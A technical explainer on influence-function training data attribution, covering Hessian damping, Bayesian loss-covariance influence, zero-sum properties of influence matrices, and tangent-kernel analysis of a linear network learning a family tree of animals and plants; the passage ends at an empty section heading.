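# How influence-based training data attribution recovers global structure in neural networks

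## What influence measures and what counts as global structure

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples changed a machine learning model's behaviour. It usually produces a score for a pair of examples, which estimates how much the model's error on one would change if the other had counted for slightly more in training. But a neural network learns from thousands or billions of examples at once, and people often want to know how it treats many of them together, for instance whether it handles all dogs alike. Whether many pairwise scores can show this larger organisation depends first on what the scores measure.

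### From retraining to a formula

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. The loss on an example measures how badly the network predicts it. The training loss is the sum of these losses over the training set, and training adjusts the weights to make this sum small. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change as the weights move, and therefore how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

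The direct way to find out what an example did is leave-one-out retraining: delete the example, train again, and measure what changes. For a million examples that means a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining with a tool from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Suppose training example $i$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. At the old minimum the slopes of all the losses balanced. The extra weight adds $\epsilon g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, so the minimum has to shift until the slopes balance again. To first order the shift is $-\epsilon H^{-1} g_i$, where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian $H$ of the training loss. Multiplying the shift by the gradient $g_j$ of some target example $j$ gives the change in the target's loss. The influence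 score is the fall in that loss per unit of extra weight:

$$\text{influence}(i,j) = g_j^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

All three quantities are evaluated at the trained weights. The symbol $\top$ indicates a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results.

A positive score means that extra weight on $i$ lowers the loss on $j$, so $i$ is helpful to $j$; a negative score means that it raises the loss, so $i$ is harmful. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use this sign convention in *Under the Influence*. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they report the change in the loss rather than its decrease, so scores from their paper and others like it need their signs reversed to match. They also average the training loss over the examples instead of summing it, which multiplies every score by the number of examples and changes nothing else.

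The inverse Hessian is the less intuitive term. Koh and Liang interpret it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Where the training loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the weights a long way, because the move barely raises the loss on those examples. Leaving out the inverse Hessian gives wrong answers even in simple models. In a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, scores without it rated every training image of a 7 as helpful to a test image of a 7. When it was included, many of the images rated as harmful were 7s.

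### Three numbers and their mean

Take the numbers 1, 3 and 8, and a model with a single weight $w$ that summarises them. Let the loss on each number be half its squared distance from $w$. The training loss is then lowest at the mean, 4. The gradients there are 3, 1 and −4, and the Hessian is just the number 3. So extra weight on 1, on 3 or on 8 moves the mean by −1, −1/3 or +4/3 per unit of weight. (With Koh and Liang's averaged loss, the three shifts would be three times as large.)

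Influence scores follow by multiplying gradients in pairs and dividing by 3:

| Number given more weight | Effect on 1 | Effect on 3 | Effect on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +1 | −4 |
| 3 | +1 | +1/3 | −4/3 |
| 8 | −4 | −4/3 | +16/3 |

The numbers 1 and 3 help each other, since both pull the mean down, and both harm 8.

The example also shows that the formula gives the correct slope at the current weights, but a deletion is too large a change for that slope to predict accurately. Deleting 8 changes its weight by −1, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 4/3. It actually falls by 2, from 4 to the mean of 1 and 3. With $n$ numbers, the true shift is larger than the predicted one by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, which is 1.5 here and close to 1 for a thousand numbers. The prediction for losses is worse. The loss on 3 is only 1/2, but the score in the table predicts that deleting 8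 will reduce it by 4/3, which would make it negative, and that is impossible. The loss on 3 actually stays the same, because the mean moves from one unit above 3 to one unit below it.

### Why the inverse fails in neural networks

Now suppose the model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs their product. Every pair with a product of 4, such as 2 and 2 or 1 and 4, fits the three numbers equally well, and these pairs form a curve. The loss is constant along that curve, so the loss has zero curvature in that direction and the Hessian is singular, meaning it has no inverse. The formula is therefore undefined, even though the model still only reports a mean.

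Large networks have this problem in very many directions at once. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) describe it as one of two conceptual failures of the classical theory. Many minima are equivalent, so there is no unique answer to where the minimum moves. The other failure is that developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. At that point the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and the minimum that the derivation starts from does not exist.

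The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so a flat direction has curvature $\lambda$ and the inverse exists. Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its weights near the trained point. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that this matrix never has negative curvature, so the damped version is always invertible.

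Damping makes influence scores depend on the particular weights that training reached, as well as on the function those weights compute. In the product model with $\lambda = 1$, every score in the table shrinks to 96% of its undamped value if training ended at weights of 2 and 2, and to 98% if it ended at 1 and 4, even though both models give the same output.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the damped formula approximates the response to a change in one example's weight when training also penalises any departure from the current weights and predictions. They called this the proximal Bregman response function. They removed single examples from the training data of a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes. The predictions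 had a correlation of 0.98 with the results of the penalised problem, but only 0.22 with retraining that continued from the trained weights and −0.55 with retraining from the original starting point. Part of the mismatch with retraining may also be due to chance, since two runs on the same data can produce different networks.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They considered the derivative of the final weights with respect to the weight given to one training example, taken through every step of a long training run. They proved that, if the run settles into a minimum and some technical conditions hold, this derivative converges to the influence function, with an inverse that skips the flat directions, plus a leftover within those directions. The proof does not require a unique minimum. In their test, a regression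 on the strength of concrete, the leftover barely affected the measured predictions. In the product model it has no first-order effect on the output, because moving along the curve leaves the output at 4. So the idea of a local response still makes sense, even though the many equivalent minima make the textbook formula undefined.

### Sampling in place of inverting

The Bayesian influence function reaches the local response by a different route. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single set of trained weights $w^*$ by a cloud of weight settings around it, in which settings with a low training loss are more probable and settings far from $w^*$ less so. Extra weight on example $i$ shifts probability towards the settings where the loss on $i$ is low. If those also tend to be the settings where the loss on $j$ is low,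 then the expected loss on $j$ falls. The size of the fall, per unit of weight, is exactly the covariance of the two losses across the cloud:

$$\text{influence}(i,j) = \text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w), \ell_j(w)\big)$$

Here $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$ at the weights $w$. Kreer and colleagues define the score with a minus sign, and a positive covariance means helpful influence. The formula contains no inverse, and flat directions cause no problem because the cloud spreads out along them as far as the pull towards $w^*$ allows.

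In the three-number example without any extra pull, the cloud is a bell curve around 4 with variance 1/3, and each covariance equals the corresponding table entry plus 1/18. The table entries come from the slopes of the losses, and the 1/18 comes from their curvature. Kreer and colleagues derive the general relation, in which the classical score is the leading term of the Bayesian score when the Hessian has an inverse. With the pull towards $w^*$ included, the leading term is the damped score, with the strength of the pull, $\gamma$, in place of $\lambda$.

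Nobody can list all the settings in such a cloud for a real network, so Kreer and colleagues sample from it by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. This is ordinary training with two additions, a spring and a jitter. Each step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k \in B}\nabla \ell_k(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big) + \text{noise}$$

where $B$ is a random batch of $m$ of the $n$ training examples, $\eta$ is the step size and also the variance of the noise, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training loss confines the walk. The gradient term keeps the weights where the loss is low, the spring term draws them back to $w^*$, and the noise keeps them moving. At every step the program records the loss on each example of interest. After several such walks it computes the covariance of the recorded losses for every pair.

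Sampling is the weak point. Standard guarantees that the walk covers the cloud properly may not hold for neural networks, and there is no rigorous theory yet for choosing $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The choice matters because these settings are part of the definition of the cloud, so changing them slightly changes what the score measures. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, their scores predicted retraining less well than a standard approximation of the Hessian did, which they blame on sampling difficulties.

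### The influence matrix

Scores for all pairs of examples in a set form the influence matrix. The table for 1, 3 and 8 is one, and the loss kernel, the matrix of loss covariances between all pairs of inputs, is similar. Often the targets are separate test cases. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) define the matrix with one row per test query and one column per training example, where each cell holds the derivative of the query's result with respect to the training example's weight. Adding up the cells for a group of training examples gives a first-order forecast of the effect of removing the whole group. Chen and colleagues compute their derivatives through the entire training run, which takes a lot of compute, so they look for ways to reconstruct the matrix from a few measurements. Under their accuracy measure, the best measurements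 are the matrix's leading directions, the few patterns of scores across training examples that together account for as much of the matrix as possible.

Global structure is a pattern across the whole matrix that can't be seen in any single entry. It can be clusters of examples that help one another, a hierarchy of clusters within clusters, or a few dominant directions. The table above has a single direction, because each entry is the product of two gradients divided by 3, and two clusters, the numbers below the mean and the number above it.

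The structure a researcher finds depends on how the scores are scaled. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale each gradient to unit length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate. Applied to the three numbers, this turns every entry into +1 or −1, which preserves the clusters but hides that 8 is an outlier. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of models that generate music, splits a standardised score matrix into three layers. It subtracts each training example's average score over all generated pieces, then the part that clusters of pieces share, and treats the remainder as specific to one piece. The paper calls only the averages "global", although the shared part is just as much a pattern of the whole matrix. Its clusters come from k-means, which returns as many clusters as the user requests, so finding clusters proves little without a check against something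 outside the matrix.

Koh and Liang used "global" in a different sense, to describe a large change to the data. They wrote that "influence functions measure the effect of local changes" and left open how to ask about "more global changes", such as the effect of all the patients from one hospital on a medical model. Global structure is a large pattern in the responses to many tiny changes. A matrix could show such a pattern clearly and still fail to predict the effect of removing one hospital's patients.

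Three questions remain about any such matrix. The first is whether scores computed one pair at a time, with the network held almost fixed, can reveal how the network organises its data as a whole. The other two are whether a negative entry, which marks harmful influence, means that two examples compete for something in the network, and whether it means that the network has learned to tell them apart. Either conclusion about negative entries needs its own argument, because 1 and 8 oppose each other even in a model that has learned only a mean.

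The remaining question is how the patterns and oppositions relate to feature learning, the change in a network's internal representation that the task drives during training. In the kernel regime, a network's representation hardly changes during training, and the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Its influence matrix can still have clusters, inherited from the features it started with. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss "global rearrangements of a model's representation", because the formula describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights. A matrix computed repeatedly during training might capture these changes better. For a deep linear network, an exactly solvable simplified model, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives that the influence of a dog on a sparrow reaches its critical period earlier than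 its influence on a cat, in step with the network learning the class of animals before the class of mammals. The matter is less settled for ordinary networks. In their slides for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Kreer and colleagues listed the question of what their method can teach about a model's internal structure as one of the method's limitations.

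## What the mathematics guarantees about opposing influences

Almost every influence matrix contains harmful influence, much of it simply because training reached a minimum, where helpful and harmful scores must sum to zero over the training set. Some opposition between examples is therefore expected, and the useful finding is which examples oppose each other and why.

### Why the scores sum to zero

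At a minimum of the training loss the slopes of the individual losses balance, so the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. To sum the influence scores of every training example on one target $j$, take out the factors that do not depend on $i$:

$$\sum_i g_j^{\top} H^{-1} g_i = g_j^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_i g_i = 0$$

The influence scores of all the training examples on any target sum to zero, even if the target is a test example that played no part in training. Giving every example the same extra weight multiplies the whole training loss by a constant, which doesn't move the minimum. The sum is still zero if damping changes $H^{-1}$ to $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, or if the inverse Hessian is left out, because the training gradients themselves sum to zero at the minimum. For the numbers 1, 3 and 8, the scores on 8 are −4, −4/3 and +16/3, which sum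 to zero.

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, any training example with a nonzero gradient has a positive score on itself, $g_i^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$. The other examples' scores on it must then sum to the negative of that amount, so in any model, the rest of the training set is harmful on balance to such an example. For instance, the number 3 helps itself by 1/3, while 1 helps it by 1 and 8 harms it by 4/3, a net harm of 1/3 from the other two.

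The scores sum to zero at any stationary point, where the total slope is zero. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) proves that the formula tracks how such a point moves as one example's weight changes, and that a strict minimum stays a strict minimum if the change is small enough. At a saddle point the scores still sum to zero, but an example can have a negative score on itself.

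Rescaling breaks the zero-sum rule. For example, scaling gradients to unit length, as Sindlinger and colleagues do, turns the scores on the number 1 into +1, +1 and −1, which sum to +1 instead of 0. Anyone checking a matrix for the zero sum has to do so before normalising it.

Summing over targets is also possible, and gives one example's influence on the summed loss. *Data Summarization via Bilevel Optimization* (2021) writes this as the example's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the summed gradient. For a model fitted to all the data with equal weights, the summed gradient is zero, so every example scores zero and the scores can't rank them. The paper instead fits the model to weighted examples. The unweighted gradients then need not sum to zero, so the score can be used to select data.

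### When the sum is not zero

Many training runs include weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ that discourages large weights. At the new minimum, the sum of the training examples' slopes cancels the slope of the penalty, so $\sum_i g_i = -\delta w^*$. The scores on target $j$ then sum to $-\delta\, g_j^{\top} H^{-1} w^*$, where $H$ includes the curvature of the penalty.

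With $\delta = 1$, the best summary of 1, 3 and 8 falls from 4 to 3. The gradients become 2, 0 and −5, and the Hessian becomes 4. The scores on the number 1 are now +1, 0 and −5/2, which sum to −3/2. The sum is negative because putting more weight on all the data makes the penalty matter less, so $w$ moves back towards 4 and away from 1. The penalty acts like a fourth example with gradient 3, and its score of +3/2 on the number 1 brings the sum back to zero. Koh and Liang include any penalty in the individual losses, which makes the scores sum to zero by definition. Under weight decay, whether the scores sum to zero therefore depends partly on how the penalty is counted.

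Early stopping leaves a total gradient $G$ that is not zero, and the scores on $j$ sum to $g_j^{\top} H^{-1} G$. To first order, this sum is how much one more Newton step would reduce the loss on $j$. A Newton step moves the parameters to where the minimum would be if the loss were exactly quadratic. Koh and Liang show that a Newton step from parameters that have not converged has two parts. One follows the leftover gradient and is the same whichever example has extra weight. The other responds to the extra weight, and this is the part the influence formula tracks. Individual scores can therefore stay useful when their sum is not zero. In their tests, a small convolutional network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Damped scores for the 100 most influential examples still had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes that retraining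 produced.

In the Bayesian version, the scores on a target sum to the covariance between its loss and the total training loss. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) studies the same covariance matrix in ordinary statistical models and sketches a proof that this sum shrinks to zero as the data grow, if the prior (the weighting of the settings before any data arrive) is weak. Near its minimum, the total loss has curvature but no slope, so it varies little across the cloud of weights and can't covary much with anything.

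For the numbers 1, 3 and 8, the extra 1/18 in each covariance makes the scores on any target sum to 1/6. With $n$ numbers, this leftover is $1/(2n)$, comparable to a single entry of the matrix. It exists because extra weight on all the data tightens the cloud without moving its centre, and a tighter cloud lowers every expected loss.

A strong prior upsets the balance between opposing influences much as weight decay does. Iba corrects this with double centring, which subtracts the average training loss from each example's loss before taking covariances, so that every row sums to zero by construction. The term in the Bayesian influence function that pulls towards the trained weights upsets the balance less, because its gradient is zero at those weights and so to leading order it acts as damping. Iba's proof keeps the number of weights fixed as the data grow, so it does not cover large networks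 that have more weights than training examples.

### A hundred blue skies

Suppose 100 training images show blue sky, 60 of them with a plane and 40 without. A classifier with a single weight $w$ responds only to the sky, so it gives all 100 images the same probability of containing a plane, $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, and minimizing it gives $p = 0.6$, the share of images with a plane.

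The slope of the loss is $p - 1 = -0.4$ for a plane and $p = +0.6$ for any other image. The gradients sum to zero because the 60 planes contribute $60 \times (-0.4) = -24$ and the 40 other images contribute $40 \times 0.6 = +24$. Each loss has curvature $p(1-p) = 0.24$, so the Hessian of the summed loss is $100 \times 0.24 = 24$.

| Pair of images | Product of gradients | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
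| Two planes | 0.16 | +0.0067 |
| Two others | 0.36 | +0.015 |
| One of each | −0.24 | −0.01 |

In a plane's row, the products with the 60 planes sum to 60 × 0.16 = 9.6, and the products with the 40 other images sum to 40 × −0.24 = −9.6. In any other image's row, the products with the 40 non-planes sum to 40 × 0.36 = 14.4, and the products with the 60 planes sum to 60 × −0.24 = −14.4. Every row sums to zero, so the averages alone would suggest that these images have no effect on one another.

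The matrix itself has a very plain structure. An eigenvector is a pattern across the examples that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. Here each entry is the product of two gradients divided by 24, so only one eigenvector has a nonzero eigenvalue, and it is the list of gradients: −0.4 for every plane and +0.6 for every other image. Its sign sorts the images perfectly into the two groups. The eigenvalue is the sum of the squared gradients divided by the Hessian:

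$$\frac{60 \times 0.16 + 40 \times 0.36}{24} = 1$$

Structure can be present even when influences cancel in a sum over examples. Because every row of the matrix sums to zero, the vector that gives all examples the same value is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. In a symmetric matrix, eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the entries of any eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue must sum to zero. The cancellation therefore forces each of these eigenvectors to have both positive and negative entries.

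A small change in the weights shows what the row sum misses. With 1% more weight on every plane, $p$ rises from 0.6 to about 0.6024. With 1% more on all 100 images, it stays at 0.6, and the row sum describes only this second change. (Removing one group outright would move the prediction much further.)

Iba notes that the nonzero eigenvalues approach 1 when the model can represent the source of the data, because the average squared gradient then matches the average curvature. The sky classifier has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 because it predicts 0.6 and 60% of the images are planes. The matrix for 1, 3 and 8 has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 26/3, because half the squared distance is the right loss for a bell curve with variance 1, but these numbers have variance 26/3. A poor fit can therefore produce a large eigenvalue even when there is no important feature.

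The number of nonzero eigenvalues can be just as uninformative. In the following examples, it matched the number of parameters that the observations depended on. When Iba fitted a two-parameter curve to the life spans of 59 women in ancient Egypt, two eigenvalues stood out and the rest were negligible. A cubic curve with four coefficients, fitted to 30 points, gave four. A model of deaths by horse kick in the Prussian army, with one rate for each of 20 years, gave 20 among 280 observations. These 20 declined smoothly, with no obvious cutoff between the dominant ones and the rest.

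A more serious limit of the sky example is that harmful influence there marks a distinction the model has failed to learn. The classifier gives all 100 images the same output, so it doesn't separate planes from the rest. The eigenvector does, because the gradients contain the labels. If the classifier had a second weight that responded to visible wings, it could fit both groups, and the gradients would shrink, along with the opposition between the groups.

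### Features up to a rotation

Write the gradients as the rows of a table $G$. The whole influence matrix is then

$$M = G H^{-1} G^{\top}$$

When $H$ has positive curvature in every direction, its inverse has a square root, and each entry of $M$ is a dot product of two vectors of the form $\phi_i = H^{-1/2} g_i$. These vectors are gradients rescaled by the curvature, and Iba treats them as the feature vectors of the examples. One might hope that their coordinates correspond to features the network has learned.

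But dot products depend only on lengths and angles. Let $Q$ be any rotation, so that $Q^{\top} Q = I$, and apply it to all the vectors at once:

$$(Q\phi_i)^{\top}(Q\phi_j) = \phi_i^{\top} Q^{\top} Q\, \phi_j = \phi_i^{\top} \phi_j$$

Every coordinate may change, but $M$ stays the same.

In an example with four images, two show blue sky, one with a plane and one without, and have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The other two show blue water, one with a boat and one without, and have the vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1). The images in each pair oppose each other, and images from different pairs do not influence each other. The first coordinate seems to stand for "sky suggests a plane" and the second for "water suggests a boat".

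Rotating every vector by 45 degrees changes the plane's vector to (0.71, 0.71) and the boat's to (−0.71, 0.71). The first coordinate now stands for a contrast between sky and water, and the second for something like "blue suggests a vehicle". Both descriptions produce the same influence matrix, so we cannot choose between them by analyzing the matrix.

The eigenvectors are not unique here, because both nonzero eigenvalues equal 2 and any rotation of the two eigenvectors works equally well. Iba's result also predicts nearly equal eigenvalues for a model that fits its data well, and he warns that the eigenvectors then depend heavily on the particular dataset. When the eigenvalues differ, the eigenvectors are unique apart from their signs, but they may still not match the network's features, because eigenvectors are always at right angles to one another and features need not be.

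Identifying an individual feature therefore requires an extra assumption, such as sparsity, which means that each example involves only a few features. Sparsity selects the first description of the four images, in which every vector has a single nonzero coordinate, but leaves the order and signs of the axes arbitrary. We can't tell from the matrix whether sparsity holds for a given network.

Another option is to use examples as the axes. Iba selects them one at a time with the incomplete Cholesky decomposition, a standard shortcut for large matrices. Each step adds an example that the earlier choices explain badly. In a regression on 30 points, this method selected only one of two close neighbours, while a ranking by self-influence selected both. With a noise model that tolerates outliers, the method selected two points with close inputs because they lay at very different distances from the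 fitted curve. Merging those two points shifted the curve much more than merging the earlier pair. The selection can change with the data or numerical error, but a different set of examples spans nearly the same space.

Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so they also preserve any clusters and hierarchies built from those lengths and angles. The matrix is therefore better evidence of which examples belong together than of what those examples have in common.

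Angles also limit how much opposition is possible, since three vectors can't all point in opposite directions from one another. Suppose every pair among $n$ examples has the same correlation, defined as the dot product of their vectors divided by both lengths. If each vector is scaled to length 1, the squared length of their sum can't be negative, so the correlation can't be lower than $-1/(n-1)$, which is −1/2 for three examples and about −0.01 for a hundred. Strong opposition is therefore possible between two large groups, but not among all the members of one. The same limit applies to the loss kernel, which is a covariance matrix and therefore positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), as *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) points out.

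### When every residual is zero

Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes the classical scores much less informative. For a squared-error loss, the gradient is the residual (the output minus the target) times the gradient of the output. If every residual is zero, every gradient and every classical score is also zero, with or without damping.

If the three examples are all 4 instead of 1, 3 and 8, the mean is still 4 and the Hessian is still 3. But every entry of the influence matrix is now zero, even though all three examples depend on the same single weight.

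The Bayesian score does not vanish. Kreer and colleagues show why by expanding each loss around the trained weights. Let $\Delta = w - w^*$, and treat the cloud of weights as a bell curve centred on $w^*$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. To second order,

$$\ell_i(w) \approx \ell_i(w^*) + g_i^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H_i \Delta$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on example $i$ alone. The constant does not vary, so it contributes nothing to a covariance. The two slope terms contribute $g_i^{\top}\Sigma g_j$. A slope term paired with a curvature term contributes nothing, because the cloud is symmetric and the positive and negative values of $\Delta$ cancel. The two curvature terms contribute half a trace, a trace being the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Together:

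$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) \approx g_i^{\top}\Sigma\, g_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}(H_i \Sigma H_j \Sigma)$$

The first term is the classical score, damped or undamped, with $\Sigma$ in place of the inverse Hessian. The second term is large when both losses curve in the same directions and the weights vary a lot along them. For 1, 3 and 8, each $H_i$ is 1 and $\Sigma$ is 1/3, so the second term is the familiar 1/18. For three copies of 4, the second term is the whole covariance.

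The curvature term is usually small when the gradients are not. In the sky example it comes to 0.00005, against classical scores between 0.0067 and 0.015 in size. With more data the gap widens, since the first term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the second in proportion to $1/n^2$. (Products of one loss's slope with another's third derivative are of the same order as the curvature term, but they too vanish when the gradients do.)

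The curvature term can't produce harmful influence when every residual is zero. For squared error, the Hessian of each loss is then $H_i = \nabla f_i \nabla f_i^{\top}$, where $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of the network's output on example $i$, and the covariance reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla f_i^{\top} \Sigma \nabla f_j\big)^2$$

Because a square is never negative, the covariance can show how strongly two examples depend on the same weights, but not whether their outputs move in the same direction or in opposite ones. A harmful classical score requires nonzero gradients, and therefore some remaining error, on both examples. To this order, a harmful Bayesian score requires remaining error on at least one of them. Error on one can be enough because a residual adds a multiple of the output's curvature to that example's Hessian, so its loss may curve downwards in some directions.

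Higher-order terms can make the Bayesian score negative even when no error remains. Suppose a network has weights $a$ and $b$, and three training examples on which it outputs $a$, $b$ and $ab$. All the targets are zero, and training brings both weights to zero. Every gradient is then zero, and so is the curvature term between the first two examples, because their losses curve in different directions. But when $a$ happens to be far from zero, the third loss holds $b$ closer to zero. A high loss on the first example therefore tends to go with a low loss on the second, so the covariance of these two losses is negative. Such terms may matter more in large networks, which have many directions with no second-order curvature.

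### Separate mechanisms and zero covariance

A zero entry in the loss kernel might seem to mean that the network handles two examples with separate machinery. Adam and colleagues prove the implication in the other direction. Suppose the weights split into two sets, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the training data into two tasks. The loss on any example of task A depends only on $w_A$, and the loss on any example of task B only on $w_B$. The total loss is then a sum, $L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B)$. The probability of a setting in the cloud depends on the exponential of minus this sum, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

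$$e^{-\beta (L_A + L_B)} = e^{-\beta L_A}\, e^{-\beta L_B}$$

The pull towards the trained weights splits in the same way, because it is a sum of squared distances, one per weight. The whole distribution is therefore a factor for $w_A$ times a factor for $w_B$, so the two sets of weights are statistically independent. A loss that depends only on $w_A$ then has zero covariance with a loss that depends only on $w_B$.

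The proof uses no expansion and holds whatever the curvature of the losses. Classical influence scores between the tasks are also zero, because the Hessian splits into two blocks. At an unregularised minimum, each task's gradients sum to zero separately, so all the cancellation happens within tasks.

The assumption is strong. Adam and colleagues concede that deep networks may not keep their mechanisms in disjoint sets of weights, since a single component often serves several purposes. They also concede that the mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates. The proof still works if that change is a rotation, because the pull is equally strong in all directions. A change that skews the axes would invalidate the proof, since the pull would then mix the two sets.

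The converse is false. If two examples have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cloud is round, meaning the two weights vary independently and by the same amount, then the slope term is proportional to 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Both examples depend on both weights, but the first weight's contribution cancels the second's. This cancellation is over parameters, within a single entry of the matrix, and is unrelated to the zero sum over examples.

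Zero covariance can occur even where no change of axes could separate the examples. In the two-weight model, new axes along $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 - w_2$ give each example its own direction, so one could argue that the mechanisms were separate. A single-weight model that learns the mean of its training set has no such axes. If the training set is the numbers 0 and 1, the mean is 1/2, the gradients are +1/2 and −1/2, and the variance of the cloud is 1/2. The slope term of −1/8 and the curvature term of +1/8 cancel, so the Bayesian score is exactly zero, although the two examples share the model's only weight and the classical score between them is −1/8.

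Such a coincidence needs finely balanced numbers, and changing the 1 to any other positive number would remove it. A single zero in a loss kernel is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, but a large block of zeros between two groups of examples is much stronger evidence.

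## Fixed features and learned features: a network whose influences can be solved

A cluster can appear in an influence matrix either because the inputs were similar before training or because the network learned to treat them alike. To tell these apart, we need inputs that have nothing in common and a network whose features we can follow throughout training. A two-layer linear network that learns a small family tree of animals and plants meets both conditions, and its equations have an exact solution.

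### The tangent kernel

Consider a network that outputs one number $f_i$ for example $i$ and trains on squared error. A training step on example $i$ moves the weights by $-\eta\, r_i \nabla f_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $r_i$ the residual and $\nabla f_i$ the gradient of the output. To first order, that step changes the output on another example $j$ by

$$-\eta\, r_i\, \nabla f_i^{\top} \nabla f_j$$

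The dot product $\nabla f_i^{\top} \nabla f_j$ is the tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a correction on one example changes the output on another. The labels enter only through the residual.

Normally the gradients change as the weights move, so the kernel changes too. In the kernel regime the weights move so little that the kernel stays almost constant. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) gives the underlying approximation, in which the network's output close to a reference setting of the weights is linear in the gradient at that setting. Each example then has fixed features, which are the entries of its gradient at the start of training, and training only determines how much each feature counts. Many papers call this "lazy" learning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts it with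 "rich" learning, in which low-dimensional, task-specific representations emerge.

A network can enter the kernel regime if its layers are very wide or if its output is multiplied by a large constant. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), the original paper on the subject, *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), proved that the kernel of a fully connected network converges to a fixed one over any bounded training time as the layers become infinitely wide. With a large output multiplier, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the labels, so the features stay almost the same. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that in networks of finite width, a larger output scale makes training more linear and a smaller one promotes feature learning.

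In the kernel regime, the inputs, architecture and starting weights determine the kernel independently of the labels. At infinite width, even the particular draw of starting weights stops mattering. If the kernel between two groups of examples is zero, neither group can influence the other, whatever their labels. Where the kernel allows influence, the labels still determine its sign and size. In the earlier example of a hundred blue skies, the kernel was 1 for every pair of images, so the opposition between the planes and the other images came only from the labels.

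### Eight objects with nothing in common

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studied networks that learn which properties belong to which living things. A version with eight objects and 15 output features has since become a test case for influence. Four of the objects are animals (dog, cat, sparrow and penguin) and four are plants, including a pine.

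Each object's input is one-hot, a list of eight numbers with a 1 in that object's position and 0s elsewhere. Dog's input is therefore no more similar to cat's than to pine's. The family tree exists only in the output features, and dog shares more of these with cat than with sparrow.

A single-layer linear model has one column of weights per object, and a training step on dog changes only dog's column. So dog never influences cat during training, and deleting dog from the training data doesn't change what the model learns about the other seven objects.

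Adding a hidden layer gives the network two weight matrices. The first, $W_1$, turns the input for object $i$ into a list of activations $h_i$, its hidden representation, and the second, $W_2$, turns $h_i$ into the 15 outputs. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives the full tangent kernel of this network, which has two terms. One contains the dot product of the two inputs, which is zero for different objects. Any influence between different objects must therefore come from the other term, which contains $h_i^{\top} h_j$, the overlap of their hidden representations.

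A very wide network that starts from large random weights stays in the kernel regime, and its overlaps stay random. For representations scaled to length 1, a typical overlap is about one over the square root of the width, or 0.14 for 50 hidden units and 0.01 for 10,000. In such a wide network, dog has almost no influence on cat, and any influence it has is as likely to be harmful as helpful. Dominé and colleagues describe the infinite-width case, where the table of hidden similarities becomes the identity matrix, so each object resembles only itself.

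Nonlinear networks behave similarly. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on a version of XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds) and withheld part of the input space. The lazy networks gave inputs random, nearly perpendicular hidden representations and failed on the withheld part. The rich networks learned a low-dimensional projection suited to the task and generalised.

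With one-hot inputs, any substantial and systematic influence of dog on cat must come from a hidden layer that has learned to represent them alike. The test is unusually clean because the inputs are one-hot. Photographs of dogs and cats, by contrast, share colours and textures, so their kernel is nonzero before training starts.

### One distinction at a time

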